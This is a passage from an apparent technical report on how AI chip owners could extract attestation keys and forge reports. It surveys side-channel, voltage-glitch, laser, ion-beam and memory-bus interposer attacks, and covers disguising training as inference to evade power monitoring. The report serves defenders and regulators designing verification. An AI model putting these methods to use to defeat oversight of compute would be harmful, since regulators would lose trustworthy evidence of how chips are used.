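The computer could also hold back each answer until a fixed time has passed. Moghimi and colleagues suggest this only as a temporary fix, because somebody has to work out the longest possible signing time for each TPM. The delay wouldn't stop an AI chip's owner if it ran on his own computer, because he could switch it off. Even perfectly constant timing doesn't hide differences in power use or radiation.

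Limiting how often a chip signs slows timing attacks that need thousands of signatures. It helps much less against attacks on badly biased nonces, which need far fewer. A chip that signed once a day would release nine signatures in nine days and 60 in two months. A limit would not stop ROCA, which required no signatures.

A verifier could also watch for suspicious bursts of requests, but Moghimi and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide them by adding random delays or mixing in ordinary requests. An AI chip's owner may not need to hide them, because the verifier doesn't see requests that stay inside the owner's building.

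**Other signature schemes.** ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant scheme standardised by NIST, also uses a secret one-time value. Each signature contains *z = y + c·s*, where *y* is the one-time value, *s* is here part of the private key, and *z* and *c* are public. Anyone who learns *y* for one signature can usually solve for *s*, much as with an ECDSA nonce, so the code that generates and handles *y* needs the same care.

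Signing times in ML-DSA vary even in a correct implementation, because the signer discards some attempts and starts again. The number of attempts should reveal nothing about the key, but the varying times make testing harder, since a tester can't just check that all signatures take equally long. NIST's other quantum-resistant signature standard, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures from hash functions and has no one-time secret of this kind, but its signatures are much larger and usually slower to make.

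### From TPMs and smart cards to AI chips

Each of these attacks exploited a mistake in a particular product and did not break ECDSA or RSA in general. Several modules passed the same tests. The researchers did not test AI chips, so their work doesn't show whether an H100 leaks its key. But their results show that if an AI chip has such a flaw, its owner could extract the key from the attestation protocol's normal traffic, without a laboratory and without leaving marks for an inspector to find.

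The H100's longer key would make little difference. With four known bits per nonce, a 384-bit key requires at least 96 useful signatures, or about 1,500 in total. If the device key signs a certificate at every full reset and a reset takes a minute, the owner could collect that many in 26 hours. Timing the signatures might be harder than on a TPM. Intel's module took about 130 milliseconds to sign, long enough for timing differences to be measurable, and a faster processor would produce smaller differences. The rest of the startup process would also add noise.

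Location checks make signing time more important, because the verifier measures how quickly the chip answers. If the chip's signing time depends on the nonce, the landmarks' timing records would leak information about the nonce, and anyone who obtains them might be able to compute the key. The variation would also make the distance estimate less certain, by about 10 km for each tenth of a millisecond in optical fibre.

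A verifier can look for many of these flaws before relying on a chip, because the attacks use only the chip's outputs. He could collect a million signatures from sample chips and check whether the signing time varies. If the maker supplied samples with known keys, the verifier could compute every signature's nonce and look for bias. Testing a public key for ROCA takes microseconds. These tests cost less than a laboratory attack, but they find only the patterns the tester looks for.

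Svenda explains why these experiments often don't happen. The ideal tester would know the whole design and have advanced attack skills, the right equipment, and plenty of time. Makers know their designs but often lack the attack skills. Evaluation laboratories have the skills but too little time, and they have a commercial interest in keeping the maker as a customer. Academics have more time but usually can't see the design. When Svenda's group looked into testing the card then used for Estonian identity documents, it could get samples only by signing an agreement that would have prevented publication.

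Svenda proposes that independent testers pool their results and sign them, with a cryptographic link to the exact product tested. For AI chips, Baker and colleagues list adversarial testing as work still to be done, and suggest organising it through companies, intelligence agencies or a NIST contest.

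## Experiments that measure, disturb or open the chip

An owner may be able to extract the key from a security module even if it produces correct signatures in constant time, because the module also draws power, emits electromagnetic radiation and needs a steady supply voltage. With the chip on a workbench, the owner can measure the power and radiation, disturb the voltage, or open the package and examine the circuit. Opening the package is the most intrusive option, but some of the cheapest successful attacks on commercial processors only lowered the voltage at the right moment.

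### Measuring power and radiation

In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun recorded the power that a smart card drew while it encrypted data with DES, then the standard encryption algorithm. The attacker guesses six bits of the key. From the guess, he predicts the value of one bit that the card handled in each recording. He sorts the recordings into two piles, one for each value of that bit, averages each pile, and subtracts one average from the other. If the guess is right, the difference has a spike at the moment when the card handled the bit. If the guess is wrong, he has sorted the recordings roughly at random, so the difference stays close to zero.

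Repeating this for eight pieces of the key takes 512 guesses and gives the attacker 48 of its 56 bits, and he can find the other eight by trying every value. Kocher and colleagues used 1,000 recordings in their example and noted that a suitable recorder cost less than $400. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance when the card handles the bit, because the spike appears at that point.

In *A Side Journey to Titan* (2021), Lomné and Roche of the French company NinjaLab extracted a key from a newer product, Google's Titan, a small token that proves its owner's identity at login with an ECDSA signature. They measured the electromagnetic radiation from its security chip during 6,000 signatures, which revealed a few bits of some of the nonces. A lattice calculation, like those in the timing attacks on TPMs, then recovered the key for one account. The attack required about €10,000 of equipment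 and about ten hours with the token, four to open it and six to take measurements. They had first found the leak on a similar card whose keys they could control. Roche later found a comparable leak, EUCLEAK, in Infineon's security chips.

A thief would have trouble returning a token with its casing cut open, but an AI chip's owner would only need to collect enough signatures. A chip that signs once an hour would take 250 days to produce 6,000 signatures. If the owner can reset the chip every minute and make the device key sign a certificate each time, collecting 6,000 would take 100 hours.

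### Disturbing the supply voltage

A processor works reliably only within a certain range of voltages. If the voltage drops briefly, the processor may skip an instruction or get a comparison wrong. If the comparison was a security check, the chip may then accept something it should have rejected. Most attempts crash the chip or have no effect, so the attacker restarts it and tries again. If each attempt takes a time *t* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average wait is

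*T = t / p*.

If the attacker tries every three seconds and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the attack takes 50 minutes on average. A very unreliable attack can therefore be good enough if it is quick to repeat.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) used voltage faults against AMD's Epyc server processors. These contain a small additional processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which handles the chip's endorsement key. The endorsement key is AMD's equivalent of the device key and, like the H100's, is a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. When the chip starts, permanent code checks the public key used to verify the firmware. A voltage drop during this check made the chip accept the researchers' key. It then ran their firmware, which read out the secrets from which the chip derives its endorsement keys.

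The attack worked on all three generations of Epyc that supported AMD's protection for virtual machines at the time. The main parts cost about $42. The researchers first succeeded on each chip in less than six hours. After they found the best timing, the attack took an average of between 13.5 and 46.5 minutes to succeed, depending on the generation. As proof, they published signatures over their paper's title that anyone can check against AMD's public keys.

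AMD had designed the newest of these keys to survive a firmware flaw. The chip starts with a fused secret and hashes it 255 − *v* times, where *v* is the firmware's version number. Hashing is easy in one direction and infeasible in the other. Firmware of version 7 can therefore compute the key for version 6 by hashing once more, but it can't compute the key for version 8. If someone steals the version 7 key, AMD can release version 8 and verifiers can stop accepting the old one. (The real scheme repeats this for several parts of the firmware.)

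Buhren and Krachenfels got around this by labelling their own firmware as version 255. The permanent code then gave their firmware the unhashed secret, from which they could compute the key for every version, including ones AMD had not yet released. New firmware would also not protect the H100's attestation key if an attacker had already obtained the fused secret it depends on.

*faulTPM* (2023) adapted the attack to AMD's Ryzen processors for desktops and laptops, which run a TPM as firmware on the same kind of secure processor. The equipment cost about $195. With practice, the researchers needed two to three hours to extract a new chip's unique secret, and they could then decrypt everything the TPM had stored, including its private keys. AMD cannot fix existing chips with an update, because the fault affects permanent code. The secret never changes, so a distributor or previous owner could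 extract it and use it after passing the machine on. The same would be true of a second-hand AI chip.

On older Ryzen chips, the researchers also bypassed the hardware that blocks software from reading the secret. They had the chip encrypt with a key made of 15 bytes they knew and one byte of the secret, then compared the output with the results for all 256 possible values of that byte. Repeating this for each byte gave them the whole secret. AMD closed this gap in the Zen 3 generation, but the attack still worked. Because the researchers controlled the firmware, they could have the chip perform the first step of its key calculation and output the result, which was all they needed to decrypt the TPM's contents.

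Nvidia's Tegra X2 has had the same problem. The chip, introduced in 2016, combines a general-purpose processor with a small GPU and has been used in Tesla's driver-assistance system and Mercedes infotainment systems. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) found that the chip's permanent startup code includes a hidden loader for factory tests, which runs any program it receives without checking a signature. A fuse setting keeps the loader switched off in chips on sale, but the researchers switched it on by lowering the voltage while the chip checked that setting.

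The first success took about eight hours, but after that the attack reliably worked in under ten seconds. Bittner and colleagues read out the permanent startup code and the fused keys that protect the next stage of the firmware. They also found evidence that the startup memory contains keys Nvidia assigns to companies that build products with the chip. This memory is normally identical in every chip of a design, so breaking one chip could reveal those keys for all of them.

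Fault attacks also threaten operating licences, which need no secret on the chip, because a fault might make the chip accept a forged signature.

### Defences against voltage faults

A maker could slow these attacks by forcing the chip to wait after a failed start. With a wait of one hour, the 1,000 attempts in the earlier example would take six weeks instead of 50 minutes. But the chip would have to record each failure before the attacker could cut the power, and a fault might disrupt the recording as well.

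Smart cards commonly contain circuits that detect abnormal voltages, and Buhren and Krachenfels consider similar circuits promising for larger chips. Nvidia has patented a version in which parts of the chip with separate power supplies monitor each other. Intel has added detection circuits to its equivalent of AMD's secure processor. Buhren and Krachenfels caution that some voltage drops might cause a fault without triggering a particular detector. An attacker can also cause faults with electromagnetic pulses, which don't go through the power supply.

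Software can help by repeating important checks and representing "yes" and "no" with values that differ in many bits, so that a single error can't turn one into the other. Bittner and colleagues saw most of these measures in leaked source code for a revised version of the Tegra X1, but the X2 did not have them.

### Reading a chip with light

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker can shine a laser through the back of a chip. The reflection changes very slightly with the voltage on the transistors the laser hits, so the attacker can follow a signal without touching the circuit. Chip makers use the same technique to find defects.

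Tajik, Lohrke, Seifert and Boit tested optical probing on a commercial FPGA in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017). An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the customer can rewire by loading a design. The design is encrypted, and the chip decrypts it with a stored key. The researchers found where the decrypted design left the decryption circuit and read it there, so they obtained the design without reading the key. The optical analysis and the work of understanding the circuit took less than ten working days.

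The attack worked even though the laser could only resolve details of about 1,000 nanometres and the chip had 28-nanometre features. An attacker doesn't always need to see individual transistors, because he can repeat the operation and use its timing to separate a signal from neighbouring signals. The researchers didn't have to thin or polish the silicon, so an inspector might find no damage afterwards.

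In 2018, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues used a related method to read a 256-bit key directly from the battery-powered memory of a newer, 20-nanometre FPGA. They heated the memory with a laser while the rest of the chip was switched off, so any defence that needed the main power supply could not react. They estimated that developing the attack took less than seven hours. Enclosures that erase their keys when someone breaks in also rely on battery-powered memory, so they would have to keep the laser out.

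### Opening the package

In August 2024, the British computer company Raspberry Pi challenged hackers to read a secret stored in antifuses on its RP2350, a cheap microcontroller made with 40-nanometre technology. The prize rose to $20,000, and the company announced several winners in January 2025.

One of the winners, the security company IOActive, opened the chip and read the antifuses directly. An ion beam puts a charge on the exposed metal contacts. The charge drains away only where the antifuse below conducts, so those contacts differ in brightness from the others in the resulting image. At first, IOActive could see only whether at least one of two neighbouring antifuses was programmed, but it expected that more work would distinguish them. Until someone can tell them apart, a designer can hide a secret by storing the opposite value next to each bit, because every pair then looks the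 same.

IOActive estimated that an attacker could read the memory within days. The machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent one out for around $200 an hour, or $8,000 for forty hours. The attack destroys the chip, so the attacker would also need to spend an assumed $30,000 on an H100. The total of $38,000 is well below the $100,000 per chip that Petrie's billion-dollar attacker could spend. The H100's much smaller features would probably make the work slower and more expensive, and the method would fail if the H100's fuses contained only an encrypted form of the key.

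Three other winning entries induced faults in the RP2350, although Raspberry Pi had built voltage-glitch detectors into the chip. The company had published the chip's security features and invited attacks, so it learned of the gaps within five months of the challenge's launch.

### Traces left by long storage

An erased key can leave traces in the chip. A transistor that holds the same value for a long time wears slightly and becomes slower, and the wear differs between a 0 and a 1. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) used this effect to recover data from FPGAs that Amazon rents out and wipes between customers.

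They first stored random values on the wires of a new 16-nanometre FPGA for 200 hours at a constant 60 °C. They compared how quickly rising and falling signals travelled along each wire. The difference had shifted by one or two picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on short wires and by 10 or 11 on wires ten times as long, in opposite directions for stored 1s and 0s. When the researchers reversed the values, the trace of a 1 disappeared after 30 to 50 hours, but the trace of a 0 lasted more than 200 hours.

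On Amazon's FPGAs, some of which were probably several years old, the shift was at most about a fifth as large but still measurable. In the most realistic experiment, the researchers took no measurements until the 200 hours of storage were over, then set every wire to 0 and measured for 25 hours. The wires that had held a 1 changed noticeably as they recovered, which distinguished them from the others.

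This attack requires the attacker to rent the same physical FPGA after the victim and to know which wires held the secret. Real keys may also leave weaker traces than the test data. Drewes and colleagues found that most of the sensitive wires in OpenTitan, an open design for a security module, were shorter than the shortest wires in their experiments, although a few were almost four times as long.

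The effect does little to help someone steal an H100's device key, because that key is still in the fuses. It matters more for designs that rely on erasing a secret, either by zeroization when the module detects an intruder or by key refresh. If a module holds the same key in memory for five years, the transistors are under stress for about 43,800 hours, compared with 200 in the experiment. The wear slows down over time, so the trace would not grow in proportion, but it could be stronger than any that Drewes and colleagues measured.

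An owner can't build a timing sensor inside an AI chip as he can in an FPGA, but he might not need one. Drewes and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers recovered old data from discarded chips by switching them on and reading the values their memory cells settled to. Those attacks required possession of the chip, which the owner has.

A module can avoid most of the problem by not holding the same bits for long. Drewes and colleagues suggest inverting the data at regular intervals, such as every hour, so that each transistor spends equal time on 0 and 1. Masking a key with fresh random shares should have a similar effect. Drewes and colleagues also report that the wear is more significant in newer manufacturing processes, and AI chips are made with the newest ones.

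### The cost of repeating an attack

The table compares the experiments. The times leave out most of the research that led to each method.

| Device | Chip generation | Access | Time | Cost | Result | Repeated for each chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart card with DES | 1990s | Possession | 1,000 recordings | Recorder under $400 | Encryption key | Yes |
| Google Titan | Security chip in a token on sale in 2021 | Possession, package opened | About 10 hours, 6,000 signatures | About €10,000 | Signing key for one account | Yes |
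| AMD Epyc | Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Possession, access to circuit board | Under 6 hours to first success, then 13.5 to 46.5 minutes on average | About $42 | Endorsement keys | Yes |
| AMD Ryzen | Zen 2 and Zen 3 | Possession, access to circuit board | 2 to 3 hours | About $195 | Secret that protects the TPM's contents | Yes |
| Nvidia Tegra X2 | 2016 | Possession, modified circuit board | About 8 hours to first success, then under 10 seconds | Low, no total given | Startup code and fused keys | Yes for unique keys, no for shared ones |
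| FPGA, optical probing | 28 nm | Possession, back of chip exposed | Under 10 working days | Specialised laboratory | Decrypted design | Measurement yes, analysis no |
| Raspberry Pi RP2350 | 40 nm | Possession, chip destroyed | Days | Machine time around $200 an hour | Contents of antifuses | Yes |
| Amazon cloud FPGA | 16 nm | Rental, no physical access | 200 hours of storage, then 25 of measurement | Rental fees | Values held by the previous user | Yes |

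Almost all of these attacks have to be repeated for each chip, which is a serious obstacle only if each repetition is expensive. Suppose attacking an AI chip took three hours, as it did for the Ryzen processors. Extracting 10,000 keys would take 30,000 hours, or a year and a half for ten technicians. At $50 an hour, their labour would cost $1.5 million, or $150 per key. This would be close enough to a class break for most purposes, even though every chip has its own key.

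Inspectors might also find little evidence of a voltage attack. The attack leaves the package closed, so any traces would be on the circuit board rather than inside the chip. Buhren and Krachenfels soldered two wires to the board. The later attack on Ryzen chips used probes that only press against it.

### Transfer to data-centre AI chips

None of these experiments extracted a device key from a data-centre AI chip. The nearest targets were AMD's server processors, which have a similar kind of key in a similar kind of security module, and the Tegra X2, which is from the same company as the H100. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites physical side-channel attacks on AI hardware that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text. Those attacks show that AI computations leak information,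 but a chip performs these computations in its main circuits, not in the security module that holds its key.

A key's absence from this list is only weak evidence that the key is secure, because a state that could extract device keys would have good reason to keep that ability secret.

**Small features and metal layers.** The H100's features are much smaller than those of the FPGAs that researchers have probed with lasers. A laser spot of the same size covers many more transistors, so their signals are harder to separate. Makers mount large processors face down, with the many layers of metal wiring towards the circuit board and the back of the silicon towards the heatsink. An attacker who removes the heatsink can therefore shine the laser in from the back, where it reaches the transistors without passing through those layers. Some new manufacturing processes also run power lines across the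 back, which should make this harder.

Neither feature offers much protection against voltage faults, because the attacker disturbs the power supply from outside the chip and doesn't need to see the circuit. One of the vulnerable Ryzen processors, the 5600H, is made with 7-nanometre technology, only about one generation behind the H100's.

**Power and noise.** A busy AI chip uses hundreds of watts, and its security module probably uses a tiny fraction of that. Suppose the part of the module's power that depends on the key varies by 0.1 milliwatts, while the power of the rest of the chip varies by 10 watts. The signal is 100,000 times smaller than the noise, so the SNR, the ratio of their squares, is 10⁻¹⁰. If the constant *c* in the formula *N ≈ c / SNR* is 10, the attacker needs about 100 billion measurements, which would take over 300 years at ten a second.

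But the owner controls what the rest of the chip does. If he leaves it idle, and its power varies by only 10 milliwatts, the SNR rises to 10⁻⁴. He then needs 100,000 measurements, which take less than three hours. A small probe directly above the module would pick up even less of the noise, and if the module has its own clock, its signals have their own frequencies and are easier to separate from the noise. These figures are invented, but they show why a chip's high power consumption is an unreliable defence against the person who controls its workload.

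A security module may also do its most sensitive work while the rest of the chip is quiet. AMD's secure processor starts before the main processor cores, and the voltage attacks take place before those cores start. Separating a module from the main chip protects it from software running there but can make it easier to attack physically. Ansari describes a similar trade-off in proposals for metering AI chips: a single enclosed processor is easier to harden than thousands of security blocks spread over the chip, but is a single point of failure.

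**Measurements on an H200.** Gargiulo and Kulp put a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100 from the same generation. They made 930 five-second recordings as the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. From power use alone, their program could distinguish training, inference (running a trained model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

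To extract a key, an attacker would probably have to measure much closer to the module than is necessary to identify a workload. A training run repeats the same pattern across much of the chip, and most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, or 20,000 cycles per second. Making a signature is a much smaller and faster computation. If a module takes one millisecond to make a signature and goes through 384 steps, one for each bit of the nonce, each step lasts 2.6 microseconds and the pattern repeats at about 380 kilohertz, or 19 times 20 kilohertz. The electronics between the chip and the cable also smooth out fast changes in power.

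The H200 experiment may be more useful to a verifier than to a thief. An owner with a stolen device key can sign a false report that a chip was idle, but the signature doesn't change the power the chip draws. Gargiulo and Kulp propose that the verifier own the sensor, which would require physical access and protection against tampering. They also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. The most successful, which mixed small training updates into ordinary inference, initially escaped detection fairly often. After a rule for recognising those updates was added, the program caught at least 98 percent of the disguised runs. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

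**Nvidia's countermeasures.** After reproducing the attack on the Tegra X2, Nvidia told Bittner and colleagues that all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures against voltage faults. The H100 came out in 2022, the year after they published their results, so its designers had probably known about the problem for some time. That is a reason to expect better protection than in the Tegra X2, but it isn't a test result, and Nvidia's statement about Tegra chips doesn't cover the H100's security module. Judging by the attacks on AMD's processors, the parts for a first independent test of the H100 would cost far less than the chip.

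## Attacks on attestation in data-centre processors

An H100 gets its work from the server's main processor, usually made by Intel or AMD. In confidential computing, this host processor has its own TEE and attestation keys. In September and October 2025, two teams published three attacks on these TEEs: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three exploit the connection between the processor and its memory, and none needed more than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which the server's owner has.

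### Reading secrets from encrypted memory

A server processor keeps most of its working data in memory modules, small circuit boards that plug in next to it. The data travels over a set of wires called the memory bus. An attacker who fits a board called an interposer between a module and its socket can record the traffic.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) described an attack on SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs, which Intel calls enclaves. The attack relied on the memory addresses sent over the bus, which show where in memory a program is working even if the data is unreadable. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, which made the threat look remote.

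Current server processors encrypt data in memory with AES-XTS, in blocks of 16 bytes. The ciphertext depends on the data, the key and the address. Intel (2026) describes the method as a codebook, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same.

Suppose a program writes the bits of a secret to one address in turn, storing 16 bytes of zeros for a 0 and 16 bytes of ones for a 1. An observer sees only two ciphertexts, A and B. If they appear in the order A, B, B, A, the bits were 0110 or 1001, and an observer who knows any one bit can work out the rest without breaking the encryption. Secrets are vulnerable when a program processes them in small pieces like this. If the program instead stored a random 128-bit key in one block and never changed it, the observer would learn nothing, because there are far too many possible values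 to match to ciphertexts.

Signing programs commonly take a few bits of the signature nonce at a time and use them to select an entry from a table. If a program takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and the observer only has to recognise which one the program selected. After doing this 64 times, he knows all of a 256-bit nonce and can use the ECDSA equation to compute the private key from that one signature.

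Constant-time code, the usual remedy for timing leaks, doesn't prevent this attack, because it doesn't hide the values that pass through memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from the constant-time ECDSA code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library.

### Protections that Intel gave up for larger memories

The first version of SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, had stronger encryption. The processor kept a counter for each piece of protected memory and used it in the encryption, so that writing the same data twice gave different ciphertexts. The counters also let the processor detect replay, in which an attacker puts old data back. Most of the counters were in ordinary memory, so further counters protected them, forming a tree whose top level stayed inside the processor.

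The tree made large protected memories slow. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first published in 2021, explains that each added level protects eight times as much memory but gives the processor more counters to fetch. According to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), a survey, SGX went from at most 128 MB of protected memory on desktop processors to 512 GB on servers. Protecting 4,096 times as much memory with the tree would have taken four more levels.

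Intel dropped the tree instead. A table by Johnson and colleagues shows that, against physical attacks, server SGX no longer protects the integrity of data or prevents replay, and it keeps data confidential only from someone who sees the ciphertext once. The weakness behind the 2025 attacks had therefore been public for more than four years. Intel kept counter-based encryption for the links between processors in the same server, which don't need a counter for every piece of a large memory.

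Intel added other checks to stop software attacks. One looks for aliases, which are pairs of addresses that lead to the same place in memory. An alias could let an attacker reach protected data through an address he is allowed to use. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) created aliases on AMD servers with about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a memory module. This broke the attestation of SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for virtual machines. In response, AMD also added a check for aliases.

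### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

| Attack | Processor and memory | Equipment | What fell | What the attacker could do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | Sign false reports about enclaves |
| Battering RAM | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation, DDR4 | Under €50 | Isolation of SGX memory | Read and change an enclave's data |
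| TEE.fail on Intel | Intel Xeon, 5th generation, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Key that certifies attestation keys | Sign false reports for SGX and TDX |
| TEE.fail on AMD | AMD Epyc, Zen 5, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Signing keys of a program in a protected virtual machine | Sign as that program |

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, reads memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the team built its interposer from second-hand electronics and extracted the key SGX uses to sign attestations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that this took under 45 minutes. The researchers then used forged attestations to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that admits only machines with a genuine TEE, and received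 the secret from which the network's keys are derived.

Battering RAM interferes with the traffic between the processor and memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer that creates memory aliases while the server is running, after the startup check has found none. This gave them read and write access to any SGX-protected memory. KU Leuven says the interposer costs less than 50 euros and that Intel's and AMD's fixes for BadRAM left the underlying hardware exposed.

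In TEE.fail, the WireTap team attacked DDR5, the current type of server memory, and TDX, Intel's newer TEE, which protects whole virtual machines. They extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies a server's attestation keys, much as an H100's device key certifies the GPU's. This required only one signing operation and, according to the Ritual survey, took about 15 minutes. The server had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so it was not missing any updates. With the PCK, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and use them to sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no TEE. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest level of trust, according to the Ritual survey.

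On a server with a single processor, the PCK derives from a secret in the fuses. The researchers did not have to read the fuses, because an enclave on the main processor computes with the PCK and the enclave's working data passes over the memory bus. A maker therefore has to protect a key everywhere the chip uses it, as well as where it is stored.

The result on AMD was narrower. AMD's newest processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the software that manages virtual machines from reading those machines' encrypted memory. Chuang and colleagues bypassed it with an interposer and took keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. They do not report extracting AMD's endorsement key, which is in the separate secure processor.

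All three attacks are practical for an owner with many servers. Suppose the owner has 10,000 H100s, eight to a server. At 15 minutes per server, one technician would take about eight working weeks to extract a PCK from each of the 1,250 servers, plus the time to install the interposer. If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, without checking for specific ones, the owner needs to extract only one PCK.

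### How TEE.fail affected Nvidia's attestation

Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, names Nvidia's confidential computing alongside Intel's and AMD's TEEs. TEE.fail defeated the guarantee that Nvidia's customers rely on by breaking the host processor's attestation and then misusing a genuine attestation from a GPU. The researchers did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU.

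In normal use, a protected virtual machine on the host processor checks the GPU's attestation and sets up an encrypted connection to it. A distant customer trusts that arrangement because the host processor has attested to the virtual machine. With a stolen PCK, the deception works like this:

1. The attacker runs the customer's software on an ordinary machine without any protection.
2. He signs a false TDX report stating that the software is in a protected virtual machine.
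3. He obtains an attestation from a genuine Nvidia GPU in another computer and presents it as his own.
4. The customer checks both reports and finds valid signatures. The GPU's report is even true, but it describes a GPU that is not doing the customer's work.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with software from Phala, a company whose tools run customers' programs inside TDX. Two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without TEE protection.

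An owner with a stolen PCK still needs a real GPU to answer, and he can't change what it signs. If a future GPU counted its own work and signed the count with its own key, the stolen PCK would not let him alter the count. It would not help him in a location check either, because the signed answer would still have to travel from the GPU. It would help him a great deal if the rule concerned what a GPU has been used for. Nvidia's attestation doesn't cover the customer's program, so a verifier who wants to know which program ran currently has to rely on the host processor's attestation, which the owner can now forge.

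A verifier that kept a register of which GPU belongs in which server would notice a report borrowed from someone else's machine. The register would not help against an owner who forges the report of the server that contains the GPU.

### Responses from the three companies

Intel said in its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM that both attacks fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers. It cited its 2021 paper and said it did not plan to list the attacks in the public vulnerability database. Intel confirmed this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement published the day the TEE.fail attack became public, and named the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

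Nvidia's threat model excludes only sophisticated physical attacks, but its design depends on host processors whose makers also exclude listening in on the memory bus. An interposer that can do this costs under $1,000, so it is hard to call sophisticated, at least by price.

Intel and AMD leave physical security to whoever runs the data centre. Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. The same objection would apply to a regulator who relied on a TEE to check a chip's owner, because the owner would be in charge of the chip's physical security.

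Intel has since made its documentation more candid. The entry for confidentiality against physical attacks was "Yes", with a footnote, in the 2021 table and is "Partial" in the technical paper, which Intel revised in April 2026. The entry for replay is still "No". The paper also covers two partial defences.

Fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors offer an integrity mode that stores a 28-bit check value with every 64 bytes of data. An attacker who changes the data at random has about one chance in 268 million of passing the check. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM. It does not protect against an attacker who only observes memory traffic, as in WireTap and TEE.fail.

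Programmers can also mix random values into their data and change those values on every write. If a program put eight random bytes next to every eight bytes of data, each value could appear as any of 2⁶⁴ ciphertexts, but the program would need twice as much memory. Intel could protect the enclave that holds the PCK this way, but other programs would still be exposed. For example, Chuang and colleagues took a key from Secret's enclave without using a stolen PCK.

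Other responses are meant to establish who controls a processor. *Intel POE CoRIM Profile* (2026), a draft standard from July, defines a signed statement that binds a particular server to a named owner. A group of blockchain companies has started Proof of Cloud, in which human witnesses confirm that a processor is in a particular provider's building. Both help a customer who trusts the physical security at Google or Microsoft. They are of little use to a regulator unless the building is under independent supervision, because the owner who would sign the statement is also the suspected cheat.

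### An attack on AMD's root secret by software alone

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes an attack that went deeper than the interposer attacks by extracting the secret from which an AMD Epyc processor derives its endorsement key. The researchers used a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on AMD's secure processor, then used a flaw in the fuse circuit's access controls to read the secret. Neither step required physical access to the hardware.

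The processors belong to the Milan generation, whose endorsement keys other researchers had already extracted with voltage faults. But the software attack is a more worrying precedent for AI chips than TEE.fail, because the secret was in a dedicated security module. A software-only attack also costs almost nothing to repeat, so it is close to a class break for processors with the flaws.

### Recovery after a theft

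Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes TCB Recovery, the process Intel uses when it finds a flaw in a component it can update. Owners install the new component, and verifiers can then use attestation to recognise the servers that have it. TCB Recovery does not repair the weakness behind TEE.fail. That weakness is in the memory encryption engine, which Intel told Chuang and colleagues it cannot change with an update.

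Replacing the stolen keys is easier, and the owner can do it without buying a new processor. Processors in the same server generate shared root keys at random, sometimes after delivery, and Intel's registration service then certifies the PCK derived from them. The Ritual survey explains that a factory reset gives the server a new identity, so a verifier who accepts only the current identity will reject forgeries made under the old one.

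| Stolen secret | What can replace it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel attestation key | A new key, certified by the PCK | The new key, to the same attack |
| Intel PCK | A new server identity after a reset and registration | The new PCK, to the same attack |
| Keys inside an AMD-protected virtual machine | New keys, made by the customer | The new keys, to the same attack |
| AMD root secret (Milan) | Nothing; the processor needs replacing | Every endorsement key derived from it |

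A reset is a good remedy when somebody else has tampered with an honest owner's server, but an owner who is the attacker can reset the server, register it, and extract the new key in another 15 minutes.

The key in a second-hand processor may already have been stolen. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod asks whether a new identity, an inspection and a physical lock would together restore trust. For a regulator, that would mean resetting the server in front of an inspector and sealing it before the owner is alone with it again, so the new key's security would depend on the seal.

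Revocation wouldn't remove the maker's own copies either. Johnson and colleagues state that Intel keeps a copy of each processor's provisioning root key, which it uses to compute the PCK and issue the certificate. A thief could steal those copies without handling a server.

### AI chips with memory inside the package

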